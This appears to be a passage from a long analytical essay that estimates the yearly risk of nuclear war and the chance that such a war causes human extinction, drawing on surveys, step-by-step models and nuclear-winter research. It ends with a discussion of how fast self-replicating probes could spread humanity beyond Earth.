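A record of survival may mislead because only survivors can study it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this bias makes people underestimate the risk of disasters that could have killed everyone. Imagine 100 planets that each have a 50% chance of a catastrophe, and suppose that only one catastrophe in ten leaves survivors. On average, 50 planets escape and five others have survivors. Historians who counted catastrophes across those 55 planets would find only five, and would put the risk at 9% instead of 50%.

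In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued that the historical record needs no such correction. Suppose there are also 100 safer planets, each with only a 1% chance of catastrophe. You live on one of the 200 planets, do not know which group it belongs to, and see no catastrophe in its history. Fifty dangerous planets and 99 safe ones have such a history, so you should be about 66% sure that yours is safe. An outside observer who picked a planet at random and found no catastrophe in its past would reach the same figure. A past without catastrophe is therefore good evidence of safety, even though nobody could have observed their own extinction.

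The disagreement is about whether your own existence counts as evidence. Most people would say that a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him should suspect they meant to miss, though he could instead conclude nothing, because he would not be there to wonder if they had hit him. Thomas's side likewise treats humanity's survival as evidence. The other side takes survival for granted and then asks what the record shows. The Self-Indication Assumption, the rule that Olson and Ord used, supports Thomas's side because it gives more weight to hypotheses under which more people survive to ask the question.

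The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for asteroids or supervolcanoes, because most nuclear wars would leave millions or billions of survivors. Suppose that one nuclear war in ten would kill everyone, which is far more than most researchers believe. If the yearly risk of war were 3%, survivors would then have a 14% chance of seeing no nuclear war since 1955, instead of the 12% in the table. The correction is large only for wars that kill everyone. The absence of any nuclear war is therefore sound evidence about the risk of nuclear war in general, but anyone who accepts the bias should rely on it less when estimating the risk of extinction.

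Near misses can count as evidence even for someone who fully accepts the argument of *Anthropic Shadow*. A false alarm kills nobody, so records of false alarms are as complete as governments allow. Baum and colleagues cite this selection bias as a reason to think the true risk is higher than the historical frequency suggests, and they recommend studying incidents partly because the number of past wars is a poor guide to the risk.

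### Multiplying the steps

A third method breaks a nuclear war into steps, estimates the chance of each, and multiplies. Hellman published a calculation of this kind in 2008 that covered a single route, a crisis over Cuba that leads to a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Hellman's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a handout for his students, explains the steps:

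yearly risk = rate of initiating events × P(crisis) × P(nuclear use) × P(full-scale war)

Each probability applies only if the step before it has happened. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a crisis over Cuba: the American missiles in Turkey, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. That is a rate of 6% a year. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a crisis, so the second factor is one third, and the rate of crises is 2% a year.

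There is no historical figure for the last two steps. Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put them at no more than one in a hundred. Hellman chose a range of 10% to 50% for nuclear use. He set Bundy's figure aside because Kennedy's advisers had not known about the torpedo on B-59 and had hardly considered the battlefield weapons in Cuba. He used the same range for the last step. The table shows how much these two factors change the result.

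| Chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use | Chance that use leads to full-scale war | Yearly risk | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 10% | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.18% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 39% |

Hellman's range runs from 0.02% to 0.5%, a factor of 25, and using Bundy's odds widens it to a factor of 250. Scouras thinks the evidence can support either Kennedy's odds or Bundy's. Both men could have imagined dangers like the torpedo when they gave their odds, so we can't be sure that knowing about it would have changed them.

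The first two factors are also less certain than they look. Multiplying three events in 50 years by one crisis in three events gives one crisis in 50 years, and a single crisis is weak evidence of the underlying rate. Seeing exactly one in 50 years would not be very surprising if such crises came every 20 years on average, or every few hundred. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that Hellman should have used ranges for these factors too.

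Hellman later merged the first two steps and tried to estimate only the nearest power of ten. He rejects 10% a year because the world has survived too long for the risk to be that high. He rejects 0.1% because it would mean about a thousand years of present policies before a war became likely. At one major crisis every 66 years, those thousand years would include 15 crises like the one over Cuba, and he doubts that humanity would survive them all. That leaves about 1%, by which he means between a third of a percent and 3%.

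His lower limit again depends on the odds in a crisis. If each crisis had a one-in-three chance of war, the chance of getting through 15 without war would be 0.2%. At Bundy's one in a hundred, it would be 86%, and 0.1% a year would be a reasonable estimate. Even at Kennedy's highest odds, one crisis every 66 years adds only about 0.8% a year, so Hellman's central figure requires smaller crises and false alarms to add substantially to the risk.

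Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, applied the method to false alarms in the United States and Russia. They multiplied the rate of alarms by the chance that each would pass from one conference to the next and end in an order to launch. Those chances are hard to estimate from the American figures already described. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about 2.7 a year, and none led to a missile attack conference. If one in ten did, and the president ordered a launch in one in ten of those cases, the yearly risk would be 2.7%. If both figures were one in a hundred, it would be 0.027%. Four conferences are too few to settle which estimate is closer, because even if half of all threat assessment conferences led to a missile attack conference, there would be a 6% chance that none of the four did.

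Barrett and colleagues gave each input a range and had a computer repeatedly draw random values from those ranges, so that their answer would reflect the uncertainty. They ran one version of the model in which leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and another in which they might believe it only during a crisis. The model assumes that both satellites and radars must report an attack in calm periods, but that one kind of sensor may be enough in a crisis.

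Crises could easily account for much of the yearly risk of nuclear war. If they took up 1% of the time, and a false alarm during one were 100 times as likely to lead to a launch as one in a calm period, about half the risk would come from that 1%. An estimate based only on alarms in calm periods would miss that half.

Baum and colleagues extended this approach to every route they could think of, 14 in all. Six begin with a real threat. These are a crisis, a war in which at least one of the main combatants has nuclear weapons, or a war in which nuclear-armed states only support others, and each can escalate on purpose or by accident. In the other eight a government wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack. Four of these start with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or an attack by terrorists, and four with a false alarm. The total risk is

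rate of threats × P(first strike given a threat) + rate of false beliefs × P(launch given a false belief)

They left the numbers out because filling them in would have required "considerable guesswork". That was sensible, but it means the most complete model gives no estimate. Its main use is to show what other models omit. Hellman's 2008 calculation covers a small part of one branch, so if his inputs are right, the true risk is higher than his result.

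### Asking people to forecast

The other way to fill in the unknown steps is to ask people for their judgement. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at 30%, but told Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as good odds. Asking for numbers at least makes such misunderstandings less likely.

The study by Williams and colleagues is the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. Its experts needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The 110 experts and 41 superforecasters answered two surveys between March and August 2024, spent a median of nine hours on them and explained their answers in writing. Williams and colleagues asked for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, with the deaths falling within a five-year period. The median expert answered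 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A separate sample of 401 members of the American public gave a median of 10%.

Over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045, the experts' median of 5% comes to about 0.24% a year, and the superforecasters' median of 1% to about 0.05%. The experts disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or about 0.05% to 1% a year, with the low end matching the superforecasters' median and the high end matching Hellman's estimate.

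Williams and colleagues also asked about smaller events. The median expert saw a 1% chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test, before 2030, and a 1.3% chance of a detonation caused by a false alarm. The superforecasters' figures were 0.5% and 0.1%. A deliberate detonation would lead the median expert to quadruple their estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, for example from 5% to about 20%. A typical expert therefore thinks the world would probably avoid a catastrophe even after a deliberate detonation.

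The table converts the main estimates to yearly risks. They concern different events, so they can differ without contradicting one another.

| Source of the estimate | Event | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in a 1997 survey, reported by Williams and colleagues | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 0.68% |
| Experts in the Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including by terrorists | 2.2% |
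| Lundgren | Nuclear war | More than 1% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, later estimate | Major nuclear war | About 1% |
| Experts, Williams and colleagues | Nuclear catastrophe | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, Williams and colleagues | Nuclear catastrophe | 0.05% |

### How far to trust the forecasts

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within one to six months, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of such accuracy over decades. Because a forecast for 2045 can't be checked until then, the researchers also asked each participant to predict the median expert's answer. In earlier research, people who predicted others' forecasts did about as well as people scored against real outcomes. This is a reasonable stopgap, but most experts in a field can share the same mistaken view.

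Scouras is harsher about the Lugar survey of 2005. Its 79 experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years anywhere from 0% to 100%, and only 18 of them chose the most common range, 1–9%, so most must have been wrong whatever the true figure was. The survey also did not record their reasoning, so nobody knows why a cluster of them chose 50–59%. Some may have meant only that they had no idea. The 21 years since then without a nuclear attack do not disprove the survey's median, since even a risk of 2.2% a year would leave a 63% chance of no attack over that period.

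People disagree more when they forecast a whole chain of events. For *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) ran three one-day workshops in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would escalate from each level to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in its region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear strike on an American state.

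For one of the Chinese crises, the estimates of that last outcome differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once every second, one participant's figures implied an all-out nuclear war after about 11 seconds, and another's implied one after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Part of the gap comes from multiplying the chances of the five steps together. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance arrives at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% arrives at one in 10 billion. Specialists and forecasters did not differ in any consistent way.

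Kwong and colleagues attribute this mostly to how little anyone knows about escalation, and only partly to their method. They acknowledge that some participants struggled with conditional probability and that using a different crisis at each workshop made the results hard to compare. About two thirds of the estimates implied that leaders could probably stop a nuclear war from growing after the first use. The workshops cannot provide a yearly risk because participants took the crisis as given, but the results show that the later steps of Hellman's chain should have much wider ranges than 10% to 50%.

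One reason to trust the survey's medians more than an estimate made by multiplying the chances of separate steps is that people who forecast nuclear catastrophe directly don't have to combine five guesses, and can check their answer against the decades without a nuclear war. A yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe between 0.05% and 1% is consistent with those decades and covers the answers of most people who have studied the question. The superforecasters' figure deserves some extra weight because of their forecasting record, and the experts' figure because they know the subject, so roughly 0.1–0.3% is a fair central range. At those rates, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe within a century is between 10% and 26%.

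### What has changed since 2024

The survey participants answered before the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the American and Israeli wars with Iran, and the end of New START, but their answers suggest how such events might change their estimates. The median expert said that fighting between India and Pakistan with more than 500 deaths in a year would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by about 40%, while the median superforecaster said it would make no difference. Both groups thought that a war between Russia and the United States, which has not happened, would roughly triple the risk. Applying the full 40% increase would raise the experts' estimate from 5% to 7%, or about 0.35% a year.

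Hellman (2022) made a much larger adjustment for the war in Ukraine. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he compares the nuclear standoff to Russian roulette. He writes that the world pulled the trigger once every fifteen years before the war and has pulled it once a year since the invasion. With one bullet in six chambers, that would raise the yearly risk from about 1% to 17%. At 17% a year, the world would have had a 48% chance of avoiding nuclear war in the four years after he wrote, so the absence of one does not refute him. But 17% is about 70 times the median expert's forecast for a nuclear catastrophe, and those experts made their forecasts in the third year of the same war.

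## Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

The threat a nuclear war poses to humanity's chance of settling space depends first on whether anyone would survive. Explosions and fallout could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the resulting famine could kill billions, including many in countries far from the fighting.

### What the weapons destroy directly

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), published by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were old ones awaiting dismantling. Armed forces had deployed an estimated 4,012 warheads and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of them on missiles at high alert. The total is still falling as the United States and Russia take old warheads apart, but the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year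 running.

Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts the combined power of the usable warheads at more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. This comparison overstates the damage the warheads could do, because a bomb eight times as powerful destroys only about four times the area. Suh (2023) estimated that Russia could destroy a larger area in a first strike than any other country, about 65,000 square kilometres. That is smaller than Portugal and equal to 3.4% of the world's urban land.

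A nuclear explosion releases its energy as heat, blast and radiation. The heat travels in straight lines, burning skin and starting fires kilometres away, though a wall or thick smoke can block it. The blast wave then knocks down buildings. It can blow out some of the fires, but it also starts new ones by breaking gas pipes and scattering fuel.

Fallout is the radioactive debris that comes down after a nuclear explosion. If the fireball touches the ground, it sucks up soil and rubble, which fall downwind within about a day and can kill people far outside the destroyed area. As a rule of thumb, the radiation drops to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion multiply by seven, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour. People who stayed in a good shelter for that time would avoid most of the dose.

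The record of nuclear testing suggests that fallout could not kill everyone on Earth. Between 1945 and 1980 governments exploded about 440 megatons in the atmosphere, and today's usable warheads have a total power of about 2,000 megatons. At its peak in 1963, fallout from the tests added about 5% to the average person's yearly dose of natural radiation. A war would release its fallout all at once, and more of it would come down while still highly radioactive. Even so, an average dose 50 times the 1963 peak would be two and a half times the natural level, which would cause many cancers but would not threaten the species.

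### How smoke could cause a famine

In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues proposed that the smoke from a nuclear war might be deadlier than the explosions, and called the effect nuclear winter. It depends on a chain of events that begins with fires in cities. If there is enough to burn, small fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives a column of hot smoke upwards. A firestorm formed at Hiroshima but not at Nagasaki.

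The height the smoke reaches matters most. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins 8 to 16 kilometres up, there is no rain, so soot can stay for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which lifts the soot higher. Winds then spread it over both hemispheres.

Less sunlight would reach the ground, and the land would cool within weeks. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) reports that temperatures in models are lowest two to three years after the war. In 2007 the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The simulated world cooled by 7 to 8°C on average, more than in the last ice age. Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the simulation in 2019 with a newer model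 and found temperatures below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere even in summer.

Rainfall would also decline, because a cooler sea evaporates less water. Heated smoke and nitrogen oxides from the explosions would damage the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light would reach the ground as the smoke cleared. Many crops would fail well before the land froze, since a shorter growing season or a single cold night at the wrong time can ruin a harvest. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) points out that fishing could not make up for the lost crops, because the darkness and cold would reduce fish stocks too.

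In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people would starve at the end of this chain. They simulated how six amounts of soot would affect the main crops, livestock and ocean fisheries, and calculated how many calories each country would have once its stored food was gone. The first five rows of the table represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last represents a war between Russia and the United States with its allies.

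| Warheads exploded over cities | Power of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

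These figures assume that all international trade in food stops. Each country divides what it has so that as many people as possible get 1,911 calories a day, and everyone else starves. People eat half of the grain that would have gone to livestock, but farmers do not switch to hardier crops. These assumptions are pessimistic, but Xia and colleagues leave out some dangers, such as damage to crops from ultraviolet light and shortages of fertiliser.

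The larger wars also use more warheads than seems likely. India and Pakistan have fewer than 400 between them, and most are probably much weaker than 100 kilotons. The war in the last row sends 4,400 warheads to cities, more than all nine nuclear-armed countries now have deployed. If Russia and the United States used 2,000 warheads, a third of them on cities, and each warhead that hit a city produced as much soot as in the last row, the total would be about 23 million tonnes of soot. Going by the table, roughly a billion people would starve.

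### How much soot would rise

Scientists broadly agree that 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would be a global disaster, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. Toon, Robock and their colleagues estimated the soot from the amount of burnable material in a city, which they assumed was proportional to its population. They also assumed that most of the smoke would rise high enough to last.

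In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, instead simulated in detail the fire from a 15-kiloton explosion over a suburb of Atlanta, then applied the result to a war with 100 such explosions. In the simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and they concluded that significant global cooling was highly unlikely.

Robock's group replied that an American suburb contains much less to burn than the centre of a city in India or Pakistan. The simulation also covered only the first 40 minutes of the fire, and a firestorm can take hours to develop. Reisner's group ran the model again with more fuel and stood by its conclusion. Independent scientists can't easily repeat the work, because the laboratory's data and code are hard to obtain. But most studies that find a severe winter rely on the same few climate simulations by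 the same small group.

Scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that both sides could be right. In their model, smoke from lightly built areas stayed low and soon washed out, while smoke from areas dense with fuel reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth. Which side is right therefore depends largely on how much of a modern city would burn, and nobody has good measurements of this. Concrete and steel buildings burn less easily than the wooden houses of Hiroshima, but they are full of plastic and furniture.

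Evidence from real fires supports both sides. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to threaten harvests in Asia. It stayed low, and the harvests were unaffected. But in 2017 smoke from forest fires in Canada reached a height of 12 kilometres, then climbed to 23 kilometres over the next two months as the sun warmed it. Those fires produced hundreds of times less smoke than the largest war in the table would.

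Vasco Grilo converted the results of the two main groups into soot per kiloton and found that they differ by a factor of nearly 70. If Reisner's figure held for a war between Russia and the United States, the war would produce about 2 million tonnes of soot instead of 150 million. That is less than the smallest war in the table would produce. Hundreds of millions of people would then die, mostly in the countries that the weapons hit.

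In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), Andrew Ross argues that institutions influence the dispute. He observes that university scientists have generally found severe cooling, while scientists at laboratories that design nuclear weapons have questioned it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in doubting it, because a country that would starve after its own successful attack has less use for a first strike. But some university scientists have campaigned against nuclear weapons, so motives don't show which side is right.

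Congress asked the US National Academies to review the evidence, and their committee published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The committee ran no models of its own and did not choose between the two groups. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step and is especially large for the fires and for how people would respond. It criticised older studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, and thought a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. It mainly recommended that many groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

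The United Nations last studied the subject in 1988. In December 2024 its General Assembly created a new panel of 21 scientists. The panel's task, described in UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, includes fallout, which the American committee had to leave out. Its three working groups cover the explosions, fires and climate; the effects on people and farming; and the disruption of economies and governments, according to the chair's report to the UN, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (Cetto, 2025). One member, Manvendra Dubey, works at Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*, so the panel includes someone from the laboratory whose researchers most doubt nuclear winter. The panel was still working in November 2026 and will report in 2027.

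### Feeding people without much sunlight

Famine deaths would depend on what people did as well as on the weather. In his summary of the research for the UN panel, Jehn describes a 2024 study in which Rivers and colleagues concluded that the world could prevent many, and perhaps all, of these deaths even in a severe nuclear winter. They assumed that trade continued and that countries adapted quickly and on a large scale. Jehn works with ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

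Some of the extra food would come from crops that now feed animals or become fuel. Farmers could also move cold-tolerant crops such as potatoes and wheat towards the equator, where it would still be warm enough to grow them. Seaweed grows fast in cool, dim water. Factories could make sugar from wood, or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* found that such foods could feasibly provide balanced diets after a war that released 150 million tonnes of soot. The result assumes that industry, energy and trade would still work well enough to make and deliver the food.

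The assumption that trade and cooperation would survive is the weak point. Jehn thinks it is physically possible to produce enough food for the world, but he admits that researchers have barely studied how trade and cooperation could survive. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, exporting countries restricted sales to protect their own people, which raised prices and hurt importers. A nuclear war would give governments much stronger reasons to hoard food. It would also destroy ports and factories, and without fertiliser and pesticides harvests could fall by up to 70%. Part of that loss would add to the losses from the cold.

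How crops would grow is also uncertain, because nobody designed crop models for such dim light, and the first experiments that grow crops in it are still under way. Xia's and Rivers's figures are best read as the two ends of a range, from almost no adaptation to almost perfect cooperation.

### Why the last survivors are so hard to kill

More than a billion people survive even in the worst case in the table. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the population falls to somewhere near 8,000. Reaching that number from 8 billion would take six successive cuts of 90%, and a war that killed five people in six would fall short of the first.

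Later cuts in population would also be harder to bring about than the first. Nuclear weapons and famine kill the most people where people live close together and depend on distant farms, so the survivors of each cut would tend to live in places with fewer targets, milder weather or more food. In the simulations by Xia and colleagues, Australia's production of major crops and fish rises by 24% in the second year of the most severe winter, partly because cooler weather suits its wheat. New Zealand would do worse than Australia, but *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* identifies combinations of hardy crops, such as wheat and carrots, that could feed all New Zealanders if farmers planted enough of them.

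Food also becomes less scarce as people die. The world stores enough to feed its present population for about nine months. If one person in a hundred were left, the same stocks would be enough to feed them for 75 years, though much of the food would spoil or be out of reach.

In the most severe nuclear winter, the world would produce about 1,080 calories per person per day if people ate all the animal feed and wasted nothing. Everyone would eventually starve if this food were shared equally, but it would be enough for more than half of them if it were shared unequally. A famine therefore kills people until the rest have enough to eat, and it kills everyone only if almost no food is left anywhere.

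ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach people in every kind of environment they inhabit, and those people would have to fail to adapt. He thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, although it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. Some participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought extinction would require a state to try to kill everyone, including people in neutral countries, and succeed.

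There are still reasons for caution. Most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, so they cannot rule out slower damage to the oceans or the climate. Few scientists have studied what a nuclear war would do to wild plants and animals, and one 2023 study suggests it could cause a mass extinction. Survivors could also face several harms at once, such as cold, ultraviolet light, disease and the loss of medicine.

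In October 2026 a commission of 37 experts convened by *The Lancet*, a medical journal, placed nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top of 17 threats to health. The commission compared the threats by how many years of healthy life people could lose to them, and a war could take more of those years than any other threat without killing everyone. The headline of Benton (2026), *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, makes the ranking sound more like a prediction of extinction than it is.

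### How far the estimates differ

Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on the 2007 climate simulation, guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would have between a one in 100,000 and a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. His figure is the risk once the war has happened. Other estimates also include the chance that a war happens, and the table converts them to yearly risks.

| Source | Outcome | Chance as given | Yearly risk |
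|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 within a century | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.55% by 2100 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.074% by 2100 | 1 in 105,000 |
| Grilo | Extinction | 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year | 1 in 170 billion |

Ord's figure covers a collapse with no recovery as well as extinction, so it would be higher than the others if everyone agreed about everything else. But it is close to the superforecasters' figure and well below the experts'.

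Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 4% for superforecasters and 8% for experts, so the two groups differed by a factor of two on this question and by a factor of seven on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests, roughly, that superforecasters thought one such catastrophe in 54 would kill everyone, and experts one in 15.

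Only 13 nuclear experts answered these questions, compared with 88 superforecasters. There is also very little evidence that anyone can forecast events as rare as extinction. A person who thinks something is almost impossible may still write down a number like 0.1% because smaller numbers feel strange.

### Grilo's one in 170 billion

Grilo tried to avoid this problem by building his estimate from parts. The first is the yearly chance that somebody explodes a nuclear weapon in war. In January 2024, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of this happening before 2050 at 29%, or 1.31% a year.

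The second is the chance that such an explosion leads to a war after which the world would not have enough food, even if people shared it equally. Grilo simulated a million wars, each with a random number of explosions, averaging about 350, and a random share of them hitting cities. The soot from each kiloton also varied, over a range that included the findings of both Reisner's and Toon's groups. By interpolating between Xia's results, he calculated that food would run short above 84 million tonnes of soot. About 4.22% of the simulated wars produced more than that.

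His third number is the chance that everyone dies if food runs short in this way, which he set at one in a million. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so on average a species has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in a given year. Multiplying the three numbers gives

1.31% × 4.22% × 10⁻⁶ = 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one in 1.8 billion a year.

Grilo then combined this with an estimate from past wars. He fitted 111 kinds of statistical curve to the number of combatants who died in wars each year, whether from fighting, disease or starvation, as a share of the world's population. He then used each curve to estimate the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone. The median of the 111 answers was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about one in 16 trillion. His final figure is the geometric mean of the two estimates, the square root of their product:

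√(5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴) = 5.93 × 10⁻¹²

A geometric mean lies halfway between two numbers on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. It gives a very low estimate much more influence than an ordinary average would. Here, the ordinary average is about 47 times higher than the geometric mean.

The one-in-a-million figure is the easiest to challenge. A critic pointed out that the lifespan of mammal species reflects mostly ordinary years, whereas Grilo needed the chance of extinction during a worldwide famine. If the risk were one in a million in both cases, nuclear war would add no danger, which is absurd. Grilo replied that humans are much safer than other mammals in ordinary years, because they grow nearly twice as much food as they need, and that only a famine would put them in the position of a typical species. This answers the charge of absurdity, but the figure still rests on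 an analogy, and the lifespans of other mammal species don't show how people would fare if sunlight dimmed for several years.

Using Oman's higher guess of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million raises the result to about one in 18 million a year, before any averaging with past wars. That is still about 170 times lower than the superforecasters' figure. If famine were the only route to extinction and Grilo's first two numbers were right, one such famine in 58 would have to kill everyone to match the superforecasters' figure, and one in eight to match the experts'. Both rates look too high, given how much food and how many separate groups of people would remain. Carl Shulman, who worries more than Grilo about the indirect effects of a war, also thinks Ord's figure is too high as an estimate of extinction.

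The estimate from past wars is also fragile. One of Grilo's fitted curves gives a yearly extinction risk of 0.0219%, so a simple average across all 111 curves would be at least two in a million, about 30 million times the median he used. He chose the median so that one extreme curve could not dominate the result. Stephen Clare had earlier estimated the risk at about 0.01% a year, which he now accepts was too high. But he thought Grilo's median of one in 16 trillion showed that something had gone wrong, and objected that wars since the 1820s are a poor guide because nuclear weapons have changed how large a war can be. Grilo replied that the world's capacity to prevent damage has grown along with its capacity to cause it, and that deaths in war show no clear trend over 600 years.

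The most important objection is that nobody can be very sure of such a model. A critic argued that if there is a 10% chance that the true yearly risk is above one in 100,000, the overall estimate must be at least one in a million, however small the risk is in the other cases. The critic compared Grilo's figure to the models banks used for mortgage investments before 2008, which made the losses that followed look practically impossible.

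Grilo replied that uncertainty does not always mean danger. The human body is also complicated, but nobody thinks a person might grow ten metres tall. He added that he had already allowed for unknown dangers when he chose one in a million, and that for the superforecasters to be right, his model would have to leave out 99.9998% of the risk. The critic answered that this would not be surprising, because people have measured billions of human bodies but have never seen a large nuclear war. When a model's estimate is tiny, the critic argued, nearly all the real risk may come from the chance that the model is wrong.

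The critic has the stronger argument. Someone who was 99.9% sure of Grilo's figure, and gave the remaining 0.1% to the superforecasters' figure, would estimate a risk about 1,600 times higher than Grilo's. But doubt about his model does not justify adopting the superforecasters' figure outright. Giving that figure a weight of between 1% and 10% produces a chance of extinction between about one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 over a century. This range fits the evidence on food and survivors better than either Grilo's figure or the superforecasters' does.

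This range is based on arsenals of roughly today's size. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected 13,500 warheads by 2040, slightly more than existed then. But the United States and Russia have since lost their last treaty limits, and China is adding warheads quickly. A war fought with as many warheads as the world had in the 1980s could produce far more soot than any war Grilo simulated.

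## How soon people could live independently of Earth

The cumulative risk of nuclear war grows every year, so humanity's chance of founding a self-sustaining settlement depends heavily on how long it takes to build one. Guesses range from a couple of decades to several thousand years, mostly because people disagree about what machines will be able to do.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) make the boldest case that expansion is feasible. In *Eternity in six hours*, the two Oxford researchers asked whether humanity could send something to every galaxy it can ever reach. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies depends on a probe's speed. A probe launched today at half the speed of light could eventually reach any of 116 million galaxies, and one travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach any of 4.1 billion.

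Each probe would carry a replicator instead of people. A replicator is a machine that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds on arrival. A detailed design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator weighing 30 grams, because a one-gram acorn can already use sunlight to grow into a tree that makes more acorns. A rocket would slow the probe down on arrival. With a fusion rocket able to stop it from 80% of the speed of light, the whole probe would weigh about 15 tonnes.

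To collect this energy from the Sun, robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into space. They would turn the material into solar collectors there, which would beam power back for more mining. Each batch would take five years and be larger than the last. On these assumptions Mercury would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four, and the collectors would deliver a third of the Sun's output, about 1.27 × 10²⁶ watts.

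Electromagnetic launchers would then fire two probes at each of 762 million galaxies. Each probe needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules, so together they need 1.37 × 10³⁰. If the launchers waste half the power, the time required is

1.37 × 10³⁰ ÷ (0.5 × 1.27 × 10²⁶) ≈ 21,600 seconds

or six hours.

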